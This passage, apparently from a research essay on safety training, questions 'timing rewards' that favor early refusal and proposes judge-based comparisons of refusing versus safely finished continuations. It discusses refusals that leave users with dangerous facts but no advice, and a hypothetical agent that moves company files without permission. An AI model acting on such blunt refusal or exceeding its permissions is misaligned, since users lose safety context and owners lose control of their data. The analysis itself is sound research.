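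A timing reward is also based on the assumption that an earlier refusal is a better response, but Young concedes that finishing with added context is sometimes better. No experiment supports this point, but examples are easy to think of. A model asked which cleaning products are dangerous together might name two and the gas they produce. If it then stops, the user has the dangerous fact without the advice to keep the products apart, ventilate the room and get help after exposure.

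But context does not always help. In the fuel-siphoning example from Xu and colleagues, the warning at the end did not reduce the harm.

Whether a timing reward should favor early refusal depends on whether the remaining text can make the response safer. Developers could check this before applying the reward. For each harmful prefix, they could write one continuation that refuses and another that adds context to finish safely, then have a judge compare the complete responses. The reward would favor early refusal only where the judge rates the refusal higher. Otherwise, the model could still earn reward for turning early towards safe content, without having to refuse.

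This would require a judge that reads the whole response and doesn't simply prefer refusals, and a broader definition of recovery than a list of words such as "sorry". For agents, the best recovery may be another action. For example, an agent that has moved half of a company's files before noticing that it lacks permission may do more damage by stopping there than by moving them back.
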